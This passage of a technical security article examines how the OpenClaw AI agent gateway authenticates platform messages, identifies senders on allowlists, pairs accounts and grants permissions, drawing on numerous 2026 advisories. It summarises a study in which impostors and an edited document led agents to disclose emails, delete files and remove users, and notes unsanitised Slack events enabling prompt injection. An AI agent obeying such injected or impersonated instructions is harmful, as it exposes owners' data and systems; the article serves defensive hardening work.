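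The objection about sandboxing is weaker. The virtual machines protected the researchers' own computers but not the mailboxes and files that the agents could use. The project acknowledges that OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default. According to its current documentation, commands can also run on the host without approval by default, although Shapira and colleagues describe unrestricted shell access as a departure from the defaults they started with. Eykholt and colleagues independently reviewed OpenClaw's February code and found that it had broad access to the host and that its default agent could run programs. A default installation would have been less exposed than the one in the study, but it still gave the agent considerable power.

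Nobody repeated the attacks with stricter settings, so the account below of which failures those settings would have prevented is inferred from the paper's descriptions.

| Failure | If only the owner could message the agent on Discord | If commands ran in a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Ash disclosed emails | Prevented | Not prevented if the agent could still read the mailbox |
| An impostor had Ash's files deleted | Prevented if the allowlist used numeric IDs | Prevented only if the files were read-only |
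| An edited document led to removals from Discord | This attack prevented, but a document the owner chose to link could still carry instructions | Not prevented if the agent kept its Discord permissions |
| Large attachments put the mail server out of service | Not prevented, because they arrived by email | Not prevented |

Restricting who could message the agents would have prevented more of these failures than sandboxing. Letting untrusted people talk to the agents was therefore the most important departure from OpenClaw's advice, and the results support the one-boundary rule. They also show why an operator can't leave access decisions to the model, which may withhold a number in one reply and include it in the next. The study gives little indication of how a gateway with one owner and a strict allowlist would perform. The email attack would still be possible on such a gateway, because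 strangers can email an agent without being on the Discord allowlist.

### Shared sessions in OpenClaw 2.0

Steinberger's phrase "one trusted person per agent" is narrower than OpenClaw's written rule, which also allows a team whose members trust one another. Version 2.0 made teamwork a central feature. Groups previously couldn't work together with the same agent, according to a team statement reported by SiliconANGLE. Team members can now join a session in progress, continue the work or assign it to someone else. The OpenClaw team uses shared sessions to develop the software.

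People who share a gateway are still in one trust domain, even though roles control their access, according to Open Source For You. OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode* describes session ownership and indicators of who is present as "usability features, not security boundaries", so operators should not rely on owner pictures or filters to isolate users from each other.

These features could encourage the use that the rule excludes. In a shared document service, an owner's name and a role usually determine who can open a file, so people may expect the same from OpenClaw. Suppose four founders share a gateway and later hire a contractor. They assign the contractor a limited role, everything appears to work, and nobody notices that the group no longer meets the trust test. OpenClaw's security audit can warn about signs of mixed trust, but somebody has to run it and act on the result.

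Some evidence suggests that people misjudge the design. The developer liyouqi did so before version 2.0 was released. United Nations University's *From Laptop to Organization*, which also concerns the earlier software, warns that an architecture meant for one user becomes a security failure when an organization shares it. In the default session mode, it says, one user's conversation history, files and keys become visible to another. These accounts show that the mistake is easy to make, but not that version 2.0 has made it more common. No source gives the number of gateways shared by people who distrust each other.

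Shared sessions also have advantages for a team that meets the test. The gateway records who started a session and who gave the agent instructions, which is much better than several people using one login. Software cannot decide for a company whether its employees trust each other.

The defaults strengthen the criticism. Role limits apply only after the operator configures them, sandboxing is off, and agents can read sessions across the whole gateway. Those settings suit one person on a laptop. OpenClaw could reduce the risk by automatically narrowing session access when a second person joins. Until it does, the operator has to repeat the trust test for every new member. A contractor who should see only one code repository needs a separate gateway connected to that repository alone.

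## Checking that a message really came from the platform

Limiting a gateway to people who trust each other doesn't protect them if a stranger can send it a forged message with one of their account IDs, because that message would pass the allowlist check. The adapter therefore has to verify that a message came from the platform before it checks the sender's ID against the allowlist.

### How events reach the gateway

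| Delivery method | Example | What shows the origin | Public address needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polling | Telegram | The adapter connects to Telegram's server and checks its certificate | No |
| Outbound socket | Discord | The adapter checks Discord's certificate, then keeps the connection open | No |
| Webhook | Slack, Twilio, Telnyx | A signature or secret in each request | Yes |
| Local bridge | BlueBubbles, for iMessage | A password that the bridge and the gateway share | No, if both are on one machine or private network |

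With polling or an outbound socket, strangers have no address to send forgeries to. OpenClaw polls Telegram by default. According to Discord's *Interactions Overview*, slash commands and button presses arrive by default over a socket that Discord also calls a "Gateway", but the developer can choose a public webhook address instead.

A local bridge connects the gateway to a personal account. BlueBubbles, for example, runs on a Mac signed in to a user's Apple account and forwards iMessages to the gateway by webhook. A password sent with the webhook shows that the event came from the bridge, but the gateway has to trust the bridge to report accurately what Apple delivered.

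A bot library's guide on Mintlify recommends webhooks for bots that handle high traffic or run as several copies behind a load balancer. A personal assistant rarely does either, so its operator should choose polling or a socket where the platform offers one.

### Verifying a webhook step by step

Slack publishes an example of the request it sends when a user types the command /webhook-collect. The request carries a timestamp, 1531420618, which is a time on July 12, 2018, in seconds since the start of 1970. It also carries a signature that Slack computed with a signing secret unique to the app.

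The adapter first saves the raw body, the exact bytes that arrived. In Slack's example, the slash in the command is encoded as "%2F". If a web framework decodes the body and the adapter encodes it again, the bytes may change even if the meaning doesn't, and a genuine signature will then fail the check. The adapter also needs to limit the body's size and how long it waits for it, because at this stage anyone could be sending the data. GitLab lists an OpenClaw advisory for several webhook handlers that lacked a strict limit.

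Next, the adapter selects the secret for the right account. A Google Chat flaw on the same list involved several accounts that shared one webhook path. When a request passed verification for more than one of them, OpenClaw used the first match, so a genuine event could run under the wrong account's rules. Giving each account its own path avoids this.

Slack's signature uses HMAC, a method for computing a short code from a message and a secret key:

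HMAC(K, m) = H((K′ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K′ ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

Here H is the hash function SHA-256, which turns any input into a 256-bit value. K′ is the key padded with zeros to 64 bytes, and ipad and opad are the bytes 0x36 and 0x5c, each repeated 64 times. The symbol ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit (exclusive or), and ‖ joins them end to end. Without the key, nobody can feasibly compute the right code for a new message.

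For Slack, the message m joins a version number, the timestamp and the raw body with colons:

signature = "v0=" + hex(HMAC-SHA256(secret, "v0:" + timestamp + ":" + body))

In the example, m begins "v0:1531420618:token=xyzz" and the signature begins "v0=a2114d57". The adapter computes the signature itself and compares it with the one in the request's header. It should use a constant-time comparison, which takes the same time wherever the first difference occurs. An ordinary comparison may stop at the first wrong character, so an attacker could work out a valid signature piece by piece by measuring response times.

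A correct signature can still belong to an old request that somebody has copied. Slack's example therefore rejects any request whose timestamp is more than five minutes from the local time. The arrival times below are invented to show how the check works.

| Request | Arrival time | Difference from timestamp | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1531420620 | 2 seconds | Accept |
| Exact copy | 1531420800 | 182 seconds | Reject as a repeat |
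| Exact copy | 1531421000 | 382 seconds | Reject as too old |
| Copy with its timestamp changed to 1531421000 | 1531421000 | 0 seconds | Reject because the signature no longer matches |

Slack tells developers to check the timestamp before the signature, so the gateway doesn't compute signatures for stale requests. Either order is safe if the request must pass both checks.

The second row shows why the adapter also needs a record of recent requests. The window extends five minutes in both directions, so a request could remain acceptable for ten minutes, and the adapter should keep each entry for at least that long. The messaging provider 360dialog doesn't include a timestamp in its signatures and tells receivers to detect repeats by ID.

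The gateway has to detect a repeated request even when its signature is encoded differently. Corgea's *OpenClaw* describes a flaw in the check for repeated requests from Telnyx, a phone and messaging service. Base64 and Base64URL are two ways of writing the same bytes as text, and OpenClaw treated a repeated request as new if its signature had been rewritten from one to the other. The maintainers rated the flaw low severity because the signature check still worked, and they fixed it in version 2026.3.31.

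The adapter should parse the body and act on it only after these checks. A platform may resend an event if it receives no acknowledgment, so some repeats are genuine. If the adapter has already stored an event, it should acknowledge the repeat without running the event again. OpenClaw's Telegram webhook writes each update to a durable queue before it reports success, so a crash at that point doesn't lose the message.

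### How five platforms prove origin

| Platform | Proof in the webhook request | What the proof covers | Protection against repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | HMAC-SHA256 | Version, timestamp and raw body | Five-minute window in Slack's example |
| Discord | Ed25519 signature | Timestamp and raw body | Signed timestamp, though Discord's sample code doesn't check its age |
| Telegram | Fixed secret in a header | Nothing else in the request | A number on each update |
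| Twilio | HMAC-SHA1 by default | Webhook URL and request parameters | No separate signed timestamp |
| Telnyx | Ed25519 signature | Timestamp and raw body | Five-minute window in Telnyx's Ruby library |

With Ed25519, the platform signs requests with a private key, and the adapter verifies them with a public key that can't create signatures. Someone who steals the adapter's key therefore can't use it to forge requests. They could with a stolen HMAC secret, because HMAC uses the same key to sign and verify.

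Discord and Telnyx both use Ed25519, but their signed messages differ. Discord joins the timestamp directly to the body, while Telnyx puts a vertical bar between them, according to Hookdeck's *Telnyx Webhooks*. A shared verification function would need to use the right format for each platform.

Discord also tests its receivers by routinely sending requests with invalid signatures, and it removes a webhook address that accepts them. This would catch an adapter that accepts every request, a mistake that might otherwise go unnoticed because genuine messages would still work.

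Telegram's secret is much simpler, since every request carries the same value. Anyone who reads it in a proxy's log can attach it to their own message. The adapter can at least check it before reading the body, which isn't possible with a signature that covers the body. OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.13 read the body first, which let strangers exhaust the server's resources by sending requests, according to GitLab's *OpenClaw Telegram webhook request bodies were read before secret validation* (2026).

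The secret also has to be hard to guess. Telegram accepts secrets of 1 to 256 characters, drawn from a set of 64. A four-character secret has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible values, and an attacker making 1,000 guesses a second could try them all in under five hours. A secret of 32 random characters has 2¹⁹² possible values, too many to search. Until version 2026.3.25, OpenClaw did not slow down repeated guesses, according to OSV's *Telegram Webhook Missing Guess Rate Limiting*, an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities.

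Twilio, another phone and messaging service, is an exception to the rule about parsing last. For form data, the adapter must separate the fields, sort them by name and append them to the URL before checking the signature. Twilio's *Secure webhooks* recommends using Twilio's own library, partly because the company sometimes adds fields without notice. For JSON, Twilio puts a hash of the raw body in the signed URL, so the adapter must check both the hash and the signature.

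For production systems, Twilio prefers signing with a separate shared key, which can use SHA-256, rather than the account's main token. A header names the key, and the adapter should look up that name among the keys it already holds. Twilio's *Sign webhooks with shared keys* described the service for configuring these keys as a public beta in September 2026. Filtering by network address cannot replace checking the signature, because Twilio has no fixed range of addresses.

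### The Telnyx, Telegram and Twilio failures

OpenClaw already had code for checking requests from Telnyx, Telegram and Twilio, but certain settings caused it to skip the check.

The Telnyx flaw was in the optional voice-call plugin. GCVE's *OpenClaw is Missing Webhook Authentication in Telnyx Provider Allows Unauthenticated Requests* (2026) explains that the plugin could accept unsigned requests if the operator had not configured a public key. A program that lets a request through when it can't check it is said to fail open. Version 2026.2.14 fails closed, refusing requests unless the operator supplies the key. Developers can still turn verification off for local testing, but the plugin then shows a prominent warning at startup.

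The Telegram adapter had nearly the same flaw. If the operator turned on webhooks without setting a secret, OpenClaw could accept updates without checking the header. According to OSV, a forged update could carry the numeric ID of someone on the allowlist. Stable identifiers don't protect against this, because the attacker writes the whole update. Since version 2026.2.1, OpenClaw has required a secret to start a Telegram webhook, according to GCVE's *OpenClaw has a Telegram webhook request forgery* (2026).

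According to the advisories, the Telnyx and Telegram adapters both continued processing requests when a setting was missing. The two cases are therefore more similar than Suwansathit and colleagues suggest when they describe the Telnyx case as missing verification and the Telegram case as an incorrect skip. One test that sends an unsigned request to an adapter with no key configured could have caught both flaws.

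The Twilio flaw came from a deliberate exception for ngrok, a service that gives a program on a private machine a public address. Twilio signs the public URL, but a program behind ngrok receives requests at a local one, so it needs to reconstruct the public URL to verify the signature. An optional setting meant to help with ngrok's free tier skipped the signature check instead. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that OpenClaw's documentation called this option "less secure" rather than incorrect. OSV's *OpenClaw Twilio voice-call webhook auth bypass when ngrok loopback compatibility is enabled* (2026) rates the flaw medium, because the operator had to install the plugin, turn on the option and expose the webhook. Since version 2026.2.14, the option has only helped reconstruct the URL, and the plugin still checks the signature.

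When a check rejects genuine requests, developers are under pressure to make exceptions to it. Telnyx recommends using a helper in its software library to verify and parse events, but Hookdeck warns that the helper in some Node and Python versions expects another scheme's headers and rejects real Telnyx events. A developer who sees this should replace the helper with a correct Ed25519 check rather than turn verification off.

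Suwansathit and colleagues also write that the webhook fixes applied HMAC-SHA256 unconditionally, but Telnyx uses Ed25519, Telegram uses a fixed secret and Twilio uses HMAC-SHA1 by default.

They also count Discord among the platforms with webhook authentication failures, but there is no good reason to do so without an advisory that identifies a real webhook path. Their discussion of those failures cites no Discord advisory, and GitLab's list of OpenClaw advisories shows no such flaw. OpenClaw says it closes reports about Discord webhook signatures when the reported paths "do not exist in this repo". Discord's allowlist flaw is separate from webhook authentication.

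### Why a remote request can look local

Many gateways listen only on the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, which other machines cannot reach. To receive webhooks, the operator often adds a reverse proxy, a server that accepts requests from the internet and passes them to the gateway. The proxy usually runs on the same machine and opens its own connection to the gateway, so every request appears to come from 127.0.0.1, including requests from strangers.

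OpenClaw's BlueBubbles adapter accepted any request from a loopback address without checking the password. Requests forwarded by a proxy on the same machine also came from a loopback address, so anyone who could reach the proxy could get in. OSV's *OpenClaw has a webhook auth bypass* (2026) lists Tailscale, nginx, Cloudflare Tunnel and ngrok as setups where this could happen.

The fix took several attempts. Version 2026.2.12 removed the loopback exception and required the configured password. A second advisory about loopback trust, which OSV (2026) credits to AISLE, lists 2026.2.13 as the fixed version. In March, GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) described another change that removed a remaining way to connect without a password. An adapter that requires the password from every address does not have to decide which requests are local.

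Proxies often add forwarded headers that record the original client's address and the public URL. An adapter can use these to help check Twilio's signature, but a client can also write them. Corgea's *OpenClaw optional voice-call plugin* describes how untrusted forwarded headers could affect webhook verification before version 2026.2.3. The repaired plugin ignores these headers unless the operator explicitly trusts them. The operator should also configure the proxy to remove any copies sent by the client before adding its own. For Twilio, storing the public URL in the gateway's settings would avoid the need for these headers.

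The same danger affects mutual TLS, Slack's alternative to signatures, in which Slack presents a certificate to the operator's server. If that server is a proxy, it checks the certificate and passes the verified name to the gateway in a header. The gateway must make sure that the proxy, not the client, wrote the header.

### What a valid signature leaves unproved

The signature on roadrunner's command shows that Slack sent those bytes, provided nobody has stolen the signing secret. Slack signs commands the same way for everyone who can use the app, so the adapter still has to identify the account and check that it has permission to use the agent.

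A genuine message can still contain hostile text, because Slack signs whatever its users paste into a message. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw had passed authenticated Slack events to the agent without sanitizing them, which made prompt injection possible.

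## Establishing which account sent the message

Once the adapter has confirmed that an event came from Slack, it can find several labels for the sender, including a user ID, a username and a display name. It should compare the user ID with the allowlist, because anyone in the workspace can change their display name.

Even a stable ID may be unique only within one workspace or server. The adapter therefore needs to compare three things:

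identity = (platform, scope, stable ID)

The scope is the part of the platform where every account ID is unique. Suppose a gateway connects to two Nextcloud servers, one for a company and one for a sports club. Each server can have a user with the ID "alice". An allowlist entry that contains only "alice" admits both people. Adding the company's server to the entry restricts it to the employee.

| Platform | Stable field | Tempting mutable field | Where the stable field is unique |
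|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | Numeric user ID | Username or display name | All of Telegram |
| Slack | User ID, such as U123 | Username or display name | One workspace |
| Discord | Numeric user ID | Username or display name | All of Discord |
| Matrix | Full user ID, such as @alice:trusted.example | Display name | All of Matrix, because the ID includes the server |
| Microsoft Teams | Object ID in Microsoft's user directory | Sign-in name or display name | One organization's directory |
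| Nextcloud Talk | actor.id | actor.name | One Nextcloud server |

An administrator can change a Teams sign-in name, which looks like an email address. Someone who joins another company's Teams as a guest has a different object ID there, so the operator has to list each ID.

OpenClaw keeps a separate allowlist for each platform, so a numeric ID on the Telegram list can't admit a Discord account with the same ID. An operator who connects two Slack workspaces should also keep a separate list for each.

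Some platforms don't offer such a dependable identifier. The sample settings in OpenClaw's *fix(security): make allowFrom id-only by default with dangerous name opt-in* identify WhatsApp and Signal users by phone number, which a phone company may later reassign. For IRC, OpenClaw recommends a combination of nickname, username and host, which it calls stable. This combination is harder to copy than a nickname alone, but users generally choose their own nickname and username, and the host can change with their connection.

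### The Nextcloud Talk and Telegram repairs

Nextcloud Talk's webhook supplies both actor.id, which the server assigns, and actor.name, which the user can change. OpenClaw's adapter checked the allowlist for the ID first and, if it found no match, checked for the name.

Suppose the operator had listed "alice", the ID of a trusted user. Another user, whose ID was "mallory", could change their display name to "alice" and pass the second comparison. The adapter would then admit the wrong person, even though the operator had followed the right practice by listing an ID.

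Suwansathit and colleagues show that the fix removed the name from the matching function and from the three calls to it. The function's declared results had allowed a match by wildcard, ID or name, and the developers removed the name option, so the TypeScript compiler now reports an error if other code still expects it. According to OSV's *GHSA-r5h9-vjqc-hq3r* (2026), the flaw affected the optional Nextcloud Talk plugin up to version 2026.2.2, and version 2026.2.6 contains the fix.

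The Telegram adapter also tried the numeric ID first, then fell back to the username. It ignored case and a leading @, so an entry of "alice" matched @Alice. Only one account can hold a Telegram username at a time, which makes it harder to copy than a Nextcloud display name. But if Alice gives up her username, the next person to claim it will match her allowlist entry.

One of the project's tests checked for this behavior. Its title began "allows group messages from senders in allowFrom (by username)", and it passed if the adapter handled the message once. The developers reversed the test. Its title now begins "blocks group messages when allowFrom is configured with @username entries", and it passes if the adapter handles no messages.

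The repaired adapter, in version 2026.2.14, does not accept usernames in the allowlist. This would have locked out legitimate users on existing installations, so the developers added a migration to the command `openclaw doctor --fix`. It looks up each username on Telegram and writes the matching account's numeric ID into the settings. The command needs the bot's token and may not find every account, according to OSV's *GHSA-mj5r-hh7j-4gxf* (2026). A separate security audit warns about any usernames that remain.

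During the migration, Telegram can only identify each username's current holder. If @alice changed hands before the operator ran the command, the command would save the new holder's ID. The operator should therefore confirm each ID with the person concerned, perhaps by comparing it with the ID on a message they know that person sent.

The severity ratings overstate the difference between these two flaws. On CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10, the Nextcloud flaw scores 9.3 and the Telegram flaw 6.9. The gap is partly due to the Nextcloud flaw being rated as having a high impact on confidentiality and integrity, and the Telegram flaw a low impact on both. But an agent with the same tools could do the same damage in either case.

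### Two Matrix accounts called alice

Matrix is a network of independently run servers. Each account belongs to a home server, and its full ID contains a local name and the server's name. Anyone who runs a server can create an "alice" on it, so @alice:trusted.example and @alice:evil.example can belong to different people.

OpenClaw's Matrix adapter compared allowlist entries with several labels, including the sender's display name and the local name without its server. As OSV's *GHSA-rmxw-jxxx-4cpc* (2026) explains, an entry of "alice" therefore matched accounts with that local name on different servers. Someone who already had the same local name on another server could reach the agent without changing any name.

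The adapter had discarded the server name from the Matrix ID, leaving the local part, which is unique only within a server. A rule against mutable fields would not have prevented this error, because users can't change the local part. Version 2026.2.2 compares only the full ID when a message arrives.

The adapter also had a function that converted display names in the operator's settings into full IDs. If several accounts had the same name, it chose the first. According to Miggo's *GHSA-rmxw-jxxx-4cpc*, the February fix made this function accept a name only if it had one exact match. This was safer, but the only account currently named "Alice" may still not be the one the operator meant.

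### How the problem returned in mid-2026

After the Matrix repair, OpenClaw's developers changed the Discord adapter in version 2026.2.22 to look up the IDs behind names on the allowlist and prefer those IDs in its checks. The adapter did not write the IDs into the settings file, and it still supported entries by name, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25425*.

A broader change by Steinberger turned off direct matching on names, email addresses and nicknames by default in the Discord, Slack, Google Chat, Teams, Mattermost and IRC adapters. Operators could turn it back on with the `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching` setting. The change also replaced handles such as "steipete" in the sample Discord allowlists with numeric IDs, so operators who copied the samples would no longer pick up the unsafe method.

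OpenClaw's *fix(routing): require ids for slack and msteams allowlists* extended the rule to the names of Slack channels and Teams groups. The changelog also lists a fix for group names on Zalo, a Vietnamese messaging service.

In June, new reports showed that people could still use display names to get past allowlists. Security engineer Philip Garabandic had used an AI-driven tool to search for repeats of earlier OpenClaw flaws, according to IANS Research's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026). VPNCentral's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* reports that one of the tool's detectors flagged allowlist code in five adapters and that its other detectors found nothing.

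OSV has public records for Matrix (*CVE-2026-53811*, 2026), Slack (*CVE-2026-53823*, 2026), Zalo (*CVE-2026-53857*, 2026), and Teams (*CVE-2026-62224*, 2026). The public record for Discord is in NVD (2026), a US government database.

| Adapter | Earlier repair | Date of the new record | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix | Compare full IDs when a message arrives | June 11 | 2026.5.7 |
| Slack | Turn off direct name matching by default | June 12 | 2026.5.3 |
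| Discord | Prefer IDs looked up from names, then turn off direct name matching by default | June 16 | 2026.5.7 |
| Zalo | Require stable IDs for groups | June 16 | 2026.5.3 |
| Microsoft Teams | Turn off direct name matching by default | July 17 | 2026.5.12 |

IANS Research named Teams on June 8, more than a month before the Teams flaw's record appeared and confirmed the report. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw MS Teams < 2026.5.12 Authorization Bypass* credits the finding to gracia-gu and PhilipPhil, and SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53823* also credits PhilipPhil with the Slack finding. The Teams flaw scores 2.3 and the Slack flaw 8.6, although their descriptions are very similar.

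For Slack, OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026) gives 2026.5.3 as the repaired version but lists 2026.5.3-1 as affected. The package manager npm treats a version with such a suffix as earlier than the same version without it, so 2026.5.3-1 doesn't count as a later update.

### Why the earlier repairs were not enough

The Slack advisory and the Matrix one, which Corgea reproduces, refer only to a match "through mutable display metadata" and don't identify the code responsible. VPNCentral attributes the flaws to startup, when the gateway looked up names on the allowlist and stored the matching IDs for later checks.

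This could admit the wrong person even if the adapter compared IDs correctly for every message. In a hypothetical Slack example, the operator has listed the name "Alice Chen".

| Event | ID that the running gateway accepts |
|---|---|
| The gateway starts and finds Alice's account | U111 |
| Alice shortens her display name, and someone else takes "Alice Chen" | U111 |
| The gateway restarts and looks up the name again | U222, the other person's account |
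| The other person changes their name back | U222 |

The settings file says "Alice Chen" throughout, so reading it wouldn't reveal the change.

The earlier patches support VPNCentral's explanation. After Steinberger turned off direct name matching, the documentation for Slack and Teams still described looking up allowlist names at startup. The February Matrix repair kept a similar lookup, and the Discord repair relied on one. In each case the developers secured the comparison of incoming messages but left a less obvious way for a changeable name to determine which ID the gateway trusted.

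SecureLayer7 explains the Slack flaw differently. It says the adapter compared the names on incoming messages, and that the May repair made this optional through `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching`. But Steinberger's earlier change had already added that setting to the Slack adapter and turned off direct matching. SecureLayer7 could be right only if a later change removed this protection, and the follow-up change to Slack channels kept it. The May repair may instead have applied the same setting to the startup lookup.

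Startup lookup is therefore the most likely cause for Slack, Teams, Matrix and Discord. The developers knew the lookup existed, so they probably misjudged its risk rather than overlooked the code or reintroduced an old flaw. The evidence is weaker for Zalo. Vulners' *GHSA-F5MF-3R52-R83W OpenClaw's Zalouser allowlist authorization matched mutable group names by default* shows that the earlier repair concerned group names, while the June flaw concerned individual contacts. The developers may have missed that second path.

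IANS Research reports that the maintainers fixed every finding and announced fixes that enforce matching by ID. Operators need version 2026.5.12 or later to have all five fixes, and those who install plugins separately should check that the plugins are up to date too. They should then replace any names on allowlists with IDs. OpenClaw's security audit warns about many of these names. For Teams, old startup logs may also show which ID the gateway attached to each name.

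The sample settings in OpenClaw's *Configuration — channels* still need checking before use. One Telegram group's allowlist contains "@admin", a form that the repaired adapter rejects. The Slack sample lists two user IDs followed by an asterisk, which matches every sender. An operator who copies it for a private assistant should delete the asterisk.

### Pairing a new sender

Most people don't know their numeric account IDs, so it is tempting to identify them by name instead. Pairing takes the ID from the person's own message, so nobody has to look it up. When an unknown account first messages an OpenClaw bot, the gateway creates a pending request with a code. Once the operator approves that code, the gateway saves the account's ID.

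The pairing code helps the operator identify the right request. It is not a password, since knowing it doesn't let anyone approve the request. Suppose the operator's mother and a stranger using her name and photograph both ask to pair their accounts. The operator should phone her, ask her to read out her code, and approve only the matching request. Choosing by name would repeat the mistake behind the allowlist flaws.

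Secrecy matters more in NanoClaw's setup, where the operator sends the code to the bot. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so 100 different guesses would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it. A short lifetime and a strict limit on wrong guesses keep that chance small.

OpenClaw's codes, like Hermes Agent's, expire after an hour, which makes an operator less likely to approve an old request after forgetting who made it. OpenClaw also allows only three pending requests for direct messages on each channel, so strangers can't bury a genuine request under hundreds of others. However, three unwanted accounts could fill all three places and keep a newcomer waiting. In that case, the operator can still add the newcomer's ID to the allowlist directly.

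OpenClaw stores approved senders in the gateway's credentials folder, separately from the allowlist in its main settings, according to OpenClaw's *Access control*. The "allowlist" setting for direct messages accepts senders from either place, so changing from "pairing" to "allowlist" stops new requests but doesn't remove anyone already approved. To remove someone, the operator has to check both lists.

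Pairing applies to direct messages. For groups, OpenClaw advises operators to consider who can join. A room that strangers can enter needs a list of individual senders, but a private family room may not if everyone in it is trusted.

### Linking accounts across platforms

Someone who uses Slack at work and Telegram on the train may want the agent to recognize both accounts as theirs. They could then continue a conversation on either platform, and the operator could manage one set of permissions instead of two.

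If the linked accounts have the same permissions, an intruder needs to take over only the easiest one. Suppose the Slack account requires a hardware security key, while the Telegram account relies on a code sent by text message. Someone who gains control of the phone number could reach the company's files through Telegram without breaking into Slack.

Adding accounts increases the risk further. If each account had an independent 2% chance of being taken over in a year, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of losing at least one of four would be 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. An adapter flaw can also let an intruder in. If the Discord adapter wrongly identifies an intruder as a linked user, the intruder gets that user's permissions without stealing an account.

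A gateway should link two accounts only after the person proves they control both. A matching name, email address or phone number is not enough. For example, someone already admitted through Slack could request a code there and send it to the bot from Telegram. Anyone who has this code can create the link, so the code should be long, expire quickly and work only once. The gateway should store each account's platform, scope and stable ID, so that a later name change doesn't affect the link.

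An intruder who briefly controls the Slack account could still use this process to link their own Telegram account and keep access after the owner recovers the Slack account. Requiring the operator to approve every link would help prevent this. The gateway should also notify the existing accounts, and removing a link should immediately end the access it gave.

Linking only the conversation history is safer than sharing permissions, but an intruder could still use the weaker account to read earlier messages or leave instructions that the agent reads the next time the owner writes from the stronger account. For sensitive work, separate histories and permissions are worth the inconvenience. If the operator links the accounts, the gateway should still record which one sent each message, so that it can accept a request from Slack to make a payment but refuse the same request from Telegram.

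## Deciding what a recognised sender may do

After a gateway identifies a message as coming from a colleague's account, it must still decide what to do with the message. The operator may want the colleague to be able to ask questions but not restart the server. If the gateway stores only a yes or no for each sender, anyone it admits can try everything the agent can do.

### Chatting, approving and administering

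Permission to chat lets someone send text to the agent and read its answers. A gateway should grant four other permissions separately: running commands, approving actions the gateway has put on hold, changing settings, and administering the gateway, which includes adding people and devices. Someone who can change settings may be able to turn off approvals, and someone who can add administrators can give themselves every other permission.

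OpenClaw separates some of these permissions with scopes, labels that limit what a connection to the control plane may do. They include `operator.read`, `operator.write`, `operator.approvals` and `operator.pairing`. The separation has sometimes failed. In one flaw that GitLab lists, a status request returned raw configuration values to clients that had only the read scope. Those values could include secrets, so a client might have found a password that let it do more than read.

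CVE-2026-33579, a flaw in device pairing, let a client with the pairing scope approve a device with administrator access. The function that approved new devices never checked the approver's own permissions, according to *Here's why it's prudent for OpenClaw users to assume compromise* (2026). Blink, a firm quoted in the article, warned that any network visitor could obtain the pairing scope on installations without authentication. A gateway can prevent this by not letting anyone grant a permission they don't hold.

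Permission to approve actions matters only if the gateway prompts for approval. OpenClaw's approval prompts are off until the operator turns them on. OpenClaw's blog also describes an optional "auto mode", in which a policy runs first, low-risk commands the policy doesn't cover are reviewed, and people stay involved.

An approval prompt also has to show the whole action. According to GitLab, OpenClaw's macOS app once displayed only the first 240 characters of a message that arrived through a link, but clicking "Run" ran the full message, including any instructions the user had not seen.

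### The decision as a function

The gateway can treat every request as a question with five inputs:

decision = f(sender, platform, conversation, action, resource)

The function should return "allow" only if a rule covers all five, and "deny" in every other case, including when an input is missing. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.5.6* describes a Mattermost flaw in which an event that lacked its channel type could bypass the policy for direct messages. In a related fault, the Twitch adapter let in anyone who mentioned the bot if the operator had not set any roles, even though its documentation described a strict allowlist of user IDs.

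Suppose the owner of a small company uses the agent through Slack and Telegram, and a colleague uses it through Slack. A stranger is a guest in the same Slack workspace.

| Action and resource | Owner | Colleague | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the product | Allow | Allow in the team channel | Deny |
| Read the project's files | Allow | Allow in the team channel | Deny |
| Run the project's tests | Allow | Allow in the team channel | Deny |
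| Read the owner's mailbox | Allow in a private chat | Deny | Deny |
| Run any other shell command | Allow in a private chat | Deny unless the owner approves that command | Deny |
| Approve a command | Allow in a private Slack chat | Deny | Deny |
| Change settings or add people | Allow through the control plane only | Deny | Deny |

If the owner asks for an email in the team channel, the gateway refuses because everyone there would see the answer. If the owner tries to approve a command through Telegram, it refuses because the Telegram account has weaker protection. If the colleague asks for a test run in a private chat, it refuses because no rule covers that case. The owner may have forgotten to write one, but the mistake only delays the colleague by a minute and exposes nothing.

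Some rows allow more than they appear to. For example, a colleague who can edit and run the tests can run any code they like. The owner should either treat that row as shell access or run the tests in a sandbox.

The gateway must also check the agent's tool calls against the table. If it checked only the incoming message, the colleague could ask a permitted question and receive an answer drawn from the mailbox. In OpenClaw, the surest way to enforce the mailbox row is to give the colleague a separate gateway that has no connection to the mailbox.

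### Routes that can miss the check

An adapter usually receives ordinary messages through one piece of code and other events through several more. If only the message code checks permissions, the other events can reach the agent without that check.

| Route | How it can miss the check |
|---|---|
| Slash command | The platform sends it as a separate kind of request, and the gateway may run it before the agent sees anything |
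| Button or form | The gateway may assume that whoever can see a button may press it |
| Reaction or pin | It contains no new message, so developers may treat it as harmless |
| Edited message | The check may cover the original text but not the replacement |
| Thread | A permitted reply may bring in earlier messages from other people |
| Voice call | The caller may have no account or may withhold their number |
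| Scheduled task | Nobody sends a message when it runs |

A slash-command flaw in OpenClaw's Slack adapter affected operators who had set direct messages to "open", which lets anyone in the workspace chat with the bot. The adapter treated permission to chat as permission to run privileged commands. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.2.14* scores the flaw 8.2 out of 10 and credits researcher Christos with finding it. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22453 · Npm · Openclaw* reports that the fix put slash commands in direct messages through the same allowlist and group checks as other incoming requests. Operators can now leave the chat open and still limit commands to a few people.

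Buttons and forms had a similar gap. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-32005* (2026), the adapter could accept some of their events before fully checking the sender, so a workspace member who wasn't on the allowlist could add text to an active session. Reactions and pins also bypassed the sender rules until version 2026.2.25, as VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.2.25* reports.

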